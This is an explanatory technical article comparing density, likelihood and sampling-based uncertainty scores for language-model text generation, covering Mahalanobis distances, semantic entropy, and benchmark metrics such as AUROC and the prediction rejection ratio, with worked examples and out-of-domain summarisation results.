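# Density scores, sequence likelihood and sampling-based uncertainty compared for text generation

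## What do density, likelihood and sampling-based scores measure?

Uncertainty quantification for text generation tries to give each output of a language model a number that rises as the output becomes less trustworthy. This is useful because language models write fluent text whether or not the content is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a summarisation model, trained on BBC articles, that commonly summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". A system with a good score could withhold such a summary, or pass the article to a person, and still show the outputs with low uncertainty. This practice is called selective generation.

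There are many ways to produce the number. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, implement close to thirty, and they note that the field has several competing approaches to measuring uncertainty, built on probabilities, entropies, distances and risks. In practice any of these will do if it helps to sort good outputs from bad ones. Density scores measure how far the model's internal representation of a text lies from a set of reference texts. Likelihood scores use the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. Sampling-based scores measure how much several answers to the same prompt disagree. (Another approach, prompting the model to state its own confidence, stands apart from all of these.)

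### Tokens, probabilities and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are word pieces of often three or four characters. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a decoding procedure picks one of them, and the model repeats the computation with that token added to the text. The probability of a whole output $y$ with $L$ tokens is therefore a product:

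$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid y_{<l},x)$$

Here $y_{<l}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a wrong claim early in an answer can lead to more wrong claims later. Decoding can search for the most probable continuation, which gives much the same answer on every run. It can also draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, which gives varied answers and is the method sampling-based scores rely on.

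A language model processes its input tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer represents each token as a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state at that layer. The last step of the computation converts the final layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Texts with similar subjects and style tend to produce hidden states that lie near each other, and density scores use this.

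A simple distance needs one vector per text, but a text has many tokens. In the 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues used encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. They averaged the final hidden states of the input tokens into an input embedding and those of the output tokens into an output embedding. For the many large language models that have only a decoder, Vashurin and colleagues suggest averaging the last hidden states over all generated tokens. Because an average can hide one odd token among many ordinary ones, later methods compute distances token by token.

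### Density scores

The basic density score comes from image classification. Classifiers are known to assign an abnormal image to a class with high probability when the image lies far from the boundary between two classes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaces the output probabilities with a score based on the vector the classifier computes just before them. The method fits a Gaussian distribution to the vectors of the training images in each class and measures how far a new image's vector is from the closest of these distributions.

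Text generation has no classes, so one Gaussian takes the place of many. Let $h$ be the hidden-state vector of a new text, and let $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the mean and covariance of the reference vectors. The Mahalanobis distance (MD) is

$$\mathrm{MD}(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

The covariance sets the scale, so a step of a given length adds more to the Mahalanobis distance (MD) in directions where reference texts vary less. Suppose that hidden states had only two coordinates, with reference mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4=1$ and $2^2/0.25=16$. Half the MD equals the negative logarithm of the Gaussian's density at that point, up to a constant, hence the name "density score".

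The choice of reference texts determines what counts as normal. Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the embeddings of training inputs and another to the embeddings of the corresponding human-written outputs, using 10,000 examples for summarisation and 100,000 for translation. The fit uses no quality labels for model outputs, so the link between distance and error is a hypothesis that has to be tested experimentally.

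MD has a weakness that Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, traced by splitting the distance into its separate directions:

$$\mathrm{MD}(h)=\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{l_d^{2}}{\lambda_d}$$

In this formula $l_d$ is the displacement from the mean along direction $d$ and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the reference data in that direction. When they compared two similar collections of photographs, familiar and unfamiliar images differed along the 120 directions with the largest variance and looked alike along the rest. The many uninformative directions still added to the sum and drowned the difference. The fix was to subtract a second distance, $\mathrm{MD}_0$, measured from a background distribution:

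$$\mathrm{RMD}(h)=\mathrm{MD}(h)-\mathrm{MD}_0(h)$$

This is the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). The two terms cancel in directions where reference and background vary in the same way. On the photographs, the subtraction raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

If the background in the same example has the same mean but variances of 4 and 4, both points have a background distance of 1, so their RMDs are 0 and 15. The subtraction barely lowers the second point's score because reference texts vary much less along the second axis than texts in general do. But it can hide unusual texts. The point (6, 0) is three standard deviations from the reference mean and has an MD of 9, yet its RMD is 0 because reference and background texts vary equally along the first axis. RMD measures whether a text looks less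 like the reference set than like text in general, so it can miss a text that is unusual relative to both. A negative value means the text is closer to the reference set than to the background.

RMD therefore needs two fits. In the 2021 paper, the background was the whole training set without class labels. The 2022 paper's tasks had no classes, so it used broad web data as the background, with C4 (a large scrape of English web pages) for summarisation and ParaCrawl (a corpus of web translations) for translation. For the output embeddings, the background was text that the model generated from this data. This removed the need for human-written references and included the model's typical out-of-domain failures in the background.

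Robust density estimation (RDE) addresses a different problem, the quality of the fit. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) aims to detect texts in which an attacker has swapped a few words to mislead a classifier. The hidden states had 768 dimensions, and in some directions the estimated variance was as small as $10^{-12}$. Because the MD divides by the variance, a displacement of only 0.001 in such a direction adds a million to it. Outliers in the training data also distorted the fit by pulling the estimated mean towards themselves and stretching the covariance.

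The method has a step for each fault. Kernel principal component analysis, a non-linear way of finding the directions in which data vary most, first reduces each vector $h$ to a shorter vector $r$. The Minimum Covariance Determinant procedure then searches for the subset of training vectors that forms the tightest cloud, and takes the mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ from that subset alone. The score is the ordinary distance in the reduced space:

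$$\mathrm{RDE}(h)=(r-\mu_r)^{\top}\Sigma_r^{-1}(r-\mu_r)$$

Like MD, RDE needs reference data from the task but no background set. Yoo and colleagues obtained the best AUROC with RDE in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and model. However, they tested it on classifiers under attack, so the result is little evidence that RDE can measure the quality of a generated paragraph.

### Likelihood scores

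Likelihood scores need no reference data, because the model computes the required probabilities anyway while it writes. The simplest of them takes the probability of the whole output and subtracts it from one:

$$U_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=1-P(y\mid x)$$

This score is usually called maximum sequence probability (MSP) because the output $y$ is normally the one that decoding selected as most probable. Classification papers also use MSP for maximum softmax probability, a different quantity that measures a classifier's largest class probability. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the sequence probability is $0.9\times0.5\times0.8=0.36$ and the uncertainty score is $1-0.36=0.64$.

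A product of numbers below one shrinks with every factor, so MSP penalises length. An answer of twenty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a sequence probability of 0.12. An answer of three tokens, each with probability 0.5, has almost the same one, 0.125, although every step in it was a coin toss. Perplexity removes the effect by averaging over tokens before exponentiating:

$$U_{\mathrm{Perp}}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y\mid x)\right)$$

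One can read perplexity as the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at a typical step. It is 1.11 for the long answer, 2 for the short one, and about 1.41 for the three-token output with sequence probability 0.36.

Dividing a sequence's log-probability by its length may not be the right correction. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that it assumes long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. This is sometimes roughly true, but on trivia questions with short reference answers, a long reply may well indicate uncertainty, and dividing by length discards that evidence. Kuhn and colleagues add that the practice has worked empirically but has little theoretical justification.

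A deeper limitation of both likelihood scores is that they count every token alike, so uncertainty about wording affects them as readily as uncertainty about facts. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers "density of an object" when asked for the ratio of an object's mass to its volume. "Density" carries the answer, but a low probability on "of" can dominate the total. They also examined answers from OPT-13B, an open model from 2022, to questions in the reading-comprehension dataset CoQA, and found that tokens with little bearing on the meaning accounted for most of the measured uncertainty.

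### Sampling-based scores

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For a language model the outcomes are complete texts, and there are far too many to list: with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, $V^L$ different sequences of length $L$ exist. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, studied ways to approximate the entropy from a limited set of outputs. The plainest version draws $K$ outputs at random and averages their negative log-probabilities:

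$$U_{\mathrm{MC}}(x)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y^{(k)}\mid x)$$

Monte Carlo sequence entropy covers more of the distribution than MSP, which uses a single output, but it counts two phrasings of the same fact as different outcomes.

Semantic entropy corrects for this. Kuhn and colleagues proceed in three steps. They sample several answers, sort them into groups that share a meaning, and compute the entropy over the groups instead of the strings:

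$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\log P(c\mid x),\qquad P(c\mid x)=\sum_{y\in c}P(y\mid x)$$

In their illustration, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "Rome" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33.

When sequence probabilities are not available, semantic entropy can be estimated by counting how many samples express each meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this the discrete variant and report that it performs about as well as the version that uses probabilities. Suppose five samples contain "Paris" twice, "It is Paris" twice and "Lyon" once. The three strings have shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which give an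 entropy of 1.05, but grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers the entropy to 0.50. This calculation weights each meaning by its probability, as the 2024 paper does. The 2023 paper instead approximates the sum by averaging the log-probabilities of the meanings with equal weight, which would give 0.92 here. Values of "semantic entropy" from different papers therefore need not be on the same scale.

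The score depends on how the answers are grouped. Two answers count as equivalent if a smaller language model, trained to recognise entailment, classifies each as entailing the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 cases with short answers by hand and found 92.7% of the decisions correct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA. On answers averaging more than 20 tokens, Duan and colleagues judged about 36.7% of the entailment decisions undesirable. Even a sound decision can be unhelpful. Farquhar and colleagues show a case where the method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

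Other sampling-based scores use degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into hard groups. Lexical similarity averages the word overlap between all pairs of sampled answers, so low overlap means high uncertainty. *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) proposed the degree matrix score for models that expose only their text. The score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. For the five answers about Paris and Lyon, it is 0.32 if similarity is 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise. If similarity is measured by shared words, the score rises to 0.53, because "Paris" and "It is Paris" share only one of their three distinct words.

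Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), a method from Duan and colleagues, weights each token by how much deleting it changes the meaning, and gives extra credit to sampled answers that resemble the other samples. The token weights alone can change the score. In the output with token probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the plain average of the negative log-probabilities is 0.34. If the uncertain middle token is just "of" and the weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted average is 0.26.

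Entropies and likelihoods also describe different things. Lin and colleagues use "uncertainty" for a property of the prompt and "confidence" for a property of one particular answer. Semantic entropy measures uncertainty in this sense, so in the five-sample example it is 0.50 whether the system finally displays "Paris" or "Lyon". Sequence probability is computed for a particular answer and can differ between the two. Lin and colleagues found that confidence more reliably predicts whether a given response is correct, and they criticise earlier work for using uncertainty and confidence interchangeably.

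### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information, and a better model or more training data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data or the question itself and remains however much the model learns. Lin and colleagues use mathematical proofs as an example of epistemic uncertainty, because a model trained on more problems could write better proofs. Their example of aleatoric uncertainty is the question of when, as of 2023, the Philadelphia Eagles had last won the Super Bowl. Both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season.

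The two can be separated with an ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. Malinin and Gales write the total uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction $\bar P$ and split it in two:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar P]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\Big(H[\bar P]-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[P_m]\Big)}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[P_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Disagreement between models indicates epistemic uncertainty, the part of the total that comes from missing knowledge. For example, if two models each give "yes" a probability of one half on a yes-or-no question, the total entropy is 0.69, each model's own entropy is also 0.69, and the epistemic part is zero. If one model instead gives "yes" a probability of one and the other gives it zero, the average is still one half and the total entropy is still 0.69, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the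 whole total is epistemic.

Large language models are expensive to train, so there is usually only one model rather than an ensemble. With $M=1$ the epistemic term is zero by construction, and the formula counts all of the model's entropy as aleatoric, including any part that more training would have removed. This is why papers label the same score differently. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty about meaning. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two kinds, but they attribute the errors their score detects to the model's lack of knowledge. These labels conflict less than they seem to, because the first follows from the formula and the second from what causes the answers to vary. A single model's answers can vary because of either kind of uncertainty.

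According to *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced a software library of uncertainty scores, density scores capture only epistemic uncertainty and cannot identify ambiguous inputs from a familiar domain. For example, if the reference set consists of trivia questions, the hidden state of the Super Bowl question should lie near the centre and its MD should be low, even though sampled answers would split between two years. The reverse can happen when a translation model trained on news is given a medical leaflet. The leaflet's hidden states may lie far from the reference set even where the model assigns high probability to every word it generates. Hybrid scores, which combine a density score with a likelihood score, are meant to cover both cases.

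A density score measures how unfamiliar the input or output is as a whole, which overlaps only partly with what the model doesn't know. The label "epistemic" therefore somewhat overstates what a distance can measure. A question about an obscure person, phrased like a thousand other trivia questions, would have a familiar-looking hidden state even if the answer never appeared in the training data. An unusual text, on the other hand, may be easy to translate.

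Sampling-based scores can detect errors on obscure questions if the missing knowledge makes the model's answers vary. Farquhar and colleagues call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a new random draw would change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a common misconception absorbed from its training data. These errors are hard to detect with density, likelihood or sampling-based scores, because the question looks ordinary, the tokens of the answer are probable, and all the samples agree.

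## How does a benchmark decide which score is better?

Researchers test uncertainty scores on two tasks, telling apart inputs from different datasets and ranking a model's outputs by quality. Ren and colleagues ran both on the same models. For the dataset task, they mixed BBC articles, the kind their summarisation model was trained on, with articles from other publishers, Reddit stories and chat dialogues, and measured how well each score separated the BBC articles from the rest. Nobody has to read the summaries for this task, because the source of every text is known. For the quality task, they graded the outputs and measured how well each score separated the good ones from the bad ones.

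A score can succeed at one task and fail at the other. If a model handled unfamiliar texts as well as familiar ones, a perfect detector of unfamiliar texts would be useless for selective generation. In Ren and colleagues' translation experiments, none of the scores tested identified legal texts as coming from another domain, but the model translated legal texts among the best, so withholding them would have gained nothing.

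### AUROC and Kendall's correlation

Both tasks commonly use AUROC. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on systems built from several language models, defines it as a count over pairs. Each pair consists of one positive and one negative case. It counts as 1 if the positive case has the higher uncertainty $u$, as one half if the two are tied, and as 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal P||\mathcal N|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal P}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N}\Big[\mathbf 1(u_i>u_j)+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1(u_i=u_j)\Big]$$

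In the dataset task, the positive cases $\mathcal P$ are texts from other datasets and the negative cases $\mathcal N$ are texts from the familiar one. In the quality task, the positive cases are wrong outputs. If a score has an AUROC of 0.95 for spotting Reddit stories, we therefore cannot tell from that result whether it would spot wrong answers better than another score whose AUROC on that task is 0.75.

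Suppose a model gets three of five questions right, and two uncertainty scores rank its answers from most to least uncertain. Score A gives wrong, right, wrong, right, right, while score B gives right, right, wrong, wrong, right. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. Under score A, one wrong answer ranks above all three right answers and the other ranks above two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Under score B, each wrong answer ranks above only one right answer, so the AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33, which is worse than chance.

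Chance-level AUROC is 0.5 whatever the share of wrong answers. This makes AUROC easier to read than the area under the precision–recall curve, which some studies also report. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), one model got 1,637 of 1,767 short factual questions wrong. A constant score, which contains no information, would have a precision–recall area of 0.93 on that set.

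Kendall's rank correlation also counts pairs, but it uses any two outputs and so can handle more than two levels of quality. Let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the more uncertain output is the worse one, and $D$ the number in which it is the better one. For $n$ outputs the correlation is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. A good uncertainty score correlates negatively with quality, so Ren and colleagues flip the sign to make higher values better. The five answers form ten pairs, but four of these contain answers with the same grade and count neither for nor against a score. Score A has a correlation of (5 − 1)/10 = 0.4 and score B has (2 − 4)/10 = −0.2. Because of the ties, even a perfect order would reach only 0.6, so a low correlation can partly reflect coarse grades. A common variant of the formula adjusts for ties and gives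 0.52 and −0.26.

Vashurin and colleagues object that a rank correlation is a poor measure of how much a system would gain from using the score. For example, a developer who plans to withhold the most uncertain tenth of outputs wants to know how good the rest will be.

### The abstention curve and the prediction rejection ratio

The quality-versus-abstention curve gives that information directly. For each abstention rate $\alpha$, one removes the fraction $\alpha$ of outputs with the highest uncertainty and averages the quality of those that remain. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of software that converts sentences into graphs of their meaning, rounds the number of removed outputs down to a whole number $k$. With $k$ of the $n$ outputs gone, the average quality is

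$$Q_k=\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_{n-k}}{n-k}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the output with the $i$-th lowest uncertainty. A good score makes the curve rise early. With a grade of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the five answers give these values:

| Answers rejected | Score A | Score B | Perfect order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
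| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.803 | 0.587 | 0.870 | 0.600 |

The perfect order, which papers call the oracle, rejects the worst outputs first. A random order leaves the expected quality where it was. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) places the area under a score's curve between these two limits:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{unc}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{random}}}$$

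Here the area is the average in the last row. Score A has a PRR of (0.803 − 0.600)/(0.870 − 0.600) = 0.75, and score B has (0.587 − 0.600)/(0.870 − 0.600) = −0.05. Malinin and Gales call scores with a negative ratio "perverse" because these scores tend to be higher for accurate predictions than for errors.

By this measure, score B is about as good as random rejection, yet its AUROC was clearly below chance. The difference comes from the last row before the average, where the only output left is a right answer, which raises the curve to 1. Averaging over kept outputs gives the most weight to the outputs with the lowest uncertainty, since they stay in the average longest.

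An earlier form of PRR has no such weighting. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019), an oracle's answers replace the rejected predictions, and the curve tracks the error rate of the whole set. Under this version, the five answers would give 0.67 for score A and −0.33 for score B. With right-or-wrong grades, it equals twice the AUROC minus one, so it adds no information beyond the AUROC. Vashurin and colleagues average over the kept outputs, as in the table.

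All of these measures depend only on how a score ranks the outputs. Agnimo and colleagues point out that the LM-Polygraph software computes maximum sequence probability (MSP) as a negative logarithm instead of one minus the probability, which changes the values but not the ranking. They take the square root of the Mahalanobis distance (MD), which also preserves the ranking. But they compute the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) as a difference of two square roots, and this can change the ranking. For example, an output with squared distances of 25 to the reference data and 16 to the background has an RMD of 9 without the roots, and one with squared distances of 9 and 1 has an RMD of 8. With the roots, the values are 1 and 2, so the order reverses. Two studies that both report "RMD" can therefore rank the same outputs differently.

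### Where the curve stops

Many studies leave out the right-hand end of the curve, where the system withholds nearly everything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) stops at 50% rejection so that higher rates cannot inflate the quality figures, and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) adds that rejecting more than half of all outputs is usually impractical.

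The cut-off changes the numbers a lot. If the average covers only zero, one and two rejections, it is 0.672 for score A, 0.478 for score B, 0.783 for the perfect order and still 0.600 for the random order. The PRR of score A drops to 0.072/0.183 = 0.39, because the right answer it rejects second now counts for more. The PRR of score B falls to −0.122/0.183 = −0.67, because the average no longer includes the recovery at the end of its curve.

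The detailed result tables of Vashurin and colleagues are labelled "PRR 50%". According to LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.pred_rej_area*, this is the maximum proportion of outputs to reject, so 0.5 means half of the set. For five answers, the code would round down and average over zero and one rejection only. Score A matches the perfect order up to that point, so its PRR would be 1.00, while score B's would stay at −0.67. On a test set of 2,000 outputs, the choice of cut-off still matters, although rounding has little effect.

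There is no common standard for where the curve should end. Agnimo and colleagues use the whole curve, whereas *ReDAct* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that hand over uncertain decisions, stops at 50%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% on one dataset and 30% on another, to reflect how many outputs in each contain hallucinations. This last choice makes sense because a system that has withheld all its bad outputs can't improve its results by withholding more. But because the endpoints differ, one can't compare PRR values from different papers without checking where each curve ends.

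### What the quality metrics compare

Every measure for the quality task needs a grade for each output. The simplest grade is accuracy, which is 1 if the output's final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Vashurin and colleagues use it for multiple-choice questions (the MMLU dataset) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), where the answer is a letter or a number.

Free text rarely matches a reference word for word, so ROUGE-L measures how much the two overlap. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It then calculates what fraction of each text that series makes up and combines the two fractions into a score between 0 and 1. If the reference is "The bridge is safe", the output "The bridge is not safe" scores 0.89 because it contains all four reference words in order, even though it means the opposite. "It can be crossed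 without danger" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, though its meaning is similar. Vashurin and colleagues name negation as a typical failure of such metrics. ROUGE-1, a simpler variant, counts shared single words and ignores their order.

BERTScore compares meanings more loosely. It represents each token by a hidden state from a smaller language model, matches each token to the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. The method gives credit for synonyms, but a sentence and its negation can get a high grade because most of their tokens match.

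AlignScore is a trained model that estimates whether one text supports another, so the direction of the comparison matters. Agnimo and colleagues explain that checking an answer against the reference penalises unsupported additions, while checking the reference against the answer measures how much of the reference the answer recovers. For question answering, Vashurin and colleagues treat the model's output as the evidence and the reference answer as the claim. "Paris, on the banks of the Seine" should then get full credit if the reference is "Paris", but a false remark after the right answer may not lower the score. For summaries, the two 2025 papers that stop the curve at 50% check the summary against the source document, so they don't need a human-written one.

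COMET and BLEURT are neural networks trained to predict how people would rate a translation. BLEURT compares the translation with a human reference, and the standard version of COMET also uses the source sentence. Vashurin and colleagues grade translations with COMET and AlignScore, while Ren and colleagues use BLEURT. Ren and colleagues also test a version of COMET that needs no reference as a rival to the density scores, so COMET has a different role in each study.

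Human ratings avoid some of these problems but cost more. Ren and colleagues used them for summaries because datasets differ in style. BBC summaries usually have one sentence and CNN summaries have several, so a model trained on the BBC would score lower in an automatic comparison with CNN references just for being brief. Crowd workers rated a sample of summaries from 1 to 5, and each summary's grade was the median of three ratings.

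### Why AUROC needs a threshold

Most of these metrics grade answers on a scale, but AUROC compares two classes, so researchers must first choose a threshold that separates right answers from wrong ones. Agnimo and colleagues set it at 0.5 for long answers about Wikipedia topics. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* (2026) counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L exceeds 0.1. Vashurin and colleagues describe the choices of threshold in the literature as quite arbitrary and say they make results from different papers incomparable.

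Suppose the three right answers in the example had grades of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the two wrong ones 0.3 and 0.1. Score A rejects them in the order 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, and score B in the order 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 gives the same labels as before, with AUROCs of 0.83 for A and 0.33 for B. If the threshold rises to 0.8 while the answers and scores stay the same, only the best answer still counts as right. Score A rejects only one of the other four answers before it, so its AUROC drops to 0.25. Score B rejects all four before it, so its AUROC rises to 1.00. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with real data, where one sampling-based score could come first or last on CoQA depending on the threshold.

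PRR averages the grades themselves, so it needs no line between good and bad answers. Over zero to four rejections, the average quality is 0.606 for score A, 0.591 for score B, 0.716 for the perfect order and 0.520 for random rejection. The PRR is therefore 0.44 for score A and 0.36 for score B. These values seem to describe the two scores more fairly than either pair of AUROCs, since score A rejects the best answer early, while score B keeps it to the end but rejects two decent ones first.

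PRR still depends on the spacing of the grades. LM-Polygraph rescales each dataset's grades to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't affect PRR because its numerator and denominator are multiplied by the same factor. But a metric that gave good and mediocre outputs similarly high grades would change the result, even if it ranked the outputs in the same order.

No formula can correct for a wrong grade. If a grader mistakenly marked the best of the five answers as wrong, score A's AUROC at the original threshold would rise from 0.83 to 1.00 and score B's would fall from 0.33 to 0. Liu and colleagues cite findings that automatic graders sometimes reach only 85% accuracy on popular datasets, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports substantial disagreement between word-overlap metrics and language models used as judges.

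Liu and colleagues avoid the grader by using multiple-choice questions, where the dataset already labels every option as right or wrong. They insert each option into the prompt as if the model had written it, then compute the score for that text. This removes the noise in the grades, but many of the options are answers the model would never have given, so the benchmark only indirectly tests the score on the outputs that a real system has to show or withhold.

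## Which score best detects inputs from another domain?

Density scores have succeeded most clearly on the dataset task, which is to separate familiar inputs from inputs of another kind. Ren and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) separated BBC articles from other texts far better than perplexity did. Later tests on encoder-decoder models mostly gave similar results, though perplexity sometimes did as well or better. In the few tests on decoder-only models, density scores had mixed results.

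### Summaries of news, stories and chats

For summarisation, Ren and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS, a pretrained encoder-decoder, on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They tested it on five other datasets. They call CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, which covers 38 publications, near shifts because both also contain news. The far shifts are Reddit TIFU (informal stories), ForumSum (forum conversations) and SAMSum (casual dialogues). A measure of overlap in sequences of one to four words supports this division. Against the BBC training data, unseen BBC articles score 7.3, CNN/DailyMail 6.2 and Newsroom 5.3, while the far datasets score between 1.2 and 2.8.

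The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each dataset from unseen BBC articles. "Input" scores use the hidden states of the article, and "output" scores use those of the generated summary.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Perplexity, mean of 10 dropout runs | 0.497 | 0.774 | 0.976 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
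| MD, input | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| RMD, input | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Trained classifier, input | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| MD, output | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| RMD, output | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Trained classifier, output | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

Perplexity does reasonably well on the far shifts, although both Mahalanobis distances do better. The methods differ more on the near shifts. On CNN/DailyMail, perplexity does worse than chance, because in about 58% of random pairs the BBC summary has the higher perplexity and so looks less familiar.

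This can happen because perplexity measures how predictable the summary's tokens were, and a useless summary can be very predictable. For CNN articles, the model often wrote "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that it can probably produce with few uncertain choices. A proper one-sentence summary of a BBC article can begin and continue in many ways, so each token gets a lower probability. The paper reports the low perplexities but doesn't trace their cause, so this explanation is likely but not established.

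A density score on the output can catch such a summary, because the stock sentence differs from most of the human-written BBC summaries that make up the reference set. Ren and colleagues suggest that this is why output scores beat input scores in summarisation. On CNN/DailyMail, the Mahalanobis distance (MD) has an AUROC of 0.651 on the input and 0.944 on the output.

The study does not test semantic entropy. The closest substitute, in the appendix, is an ensemble made with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network so that each run behaves like a slightly different model. Ren and colleagues generated ten outputs this way and averaged their perplexities. The ensemble beat plain perplexity on every dataset but stayed at chance on CNN/DailyMail. Because the averaged score doesn't compare the ten outputs with each other, this result is little evidence about scores based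 on disagreement between outputs.

### A trained classifier as a rival

The classifier in the table is a logistic regression that learns to tell the embeddings of the reference data from those of the background data. It uses the same two sets of texts as RMD, and the two methods are closely related. If both sets follow Gaussian distributions and are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds that a text with embedding $h$ comes from the background:

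$$\log\frac{p(\text{background}\mid h)}{p(\text{reference}\mid h)}=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{MD}(h)-\mathrm{MD}_0(h)\big)+\text{const}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{RMD}(h)+\text{const}$$

When the two Gaussians share a covariance, the squared terms in $h$ cancel, leaving a weighted sum of the coordinates of $h$, as in logistic regression. RMD estimates the two covariances separately, so it can represent curved boundaries that the classifier cannot.

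The simpler classifier often detected these inputs better than RMD, reaching 0.997 on CNN/DailyMail against RMD's 0.828. But it gave near and far datasets largely overlapping scores, whereas RMD's scores for the two news datasets fell between those for the BBC articles and those for the stories and dialogues. This ordering matters if a system should still summarise a CNN article but refuse a chat. Ren and colleagues therefore consider RMD better suited to selective generation, and its scores tracked human ratings better when they pooled all the datasets.

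### Translation and the legal exception

For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a Transformer on the English–French data from WMT15, a 2015 translation competition. Of their nine test sets, three come from WMT, five come from OPUS (a collection of translated texts), and one contains noisy Reddit comments. The sentences are short and differ less between datasets than the summarisation inputs do, so inputs from another domain are harder to detect.

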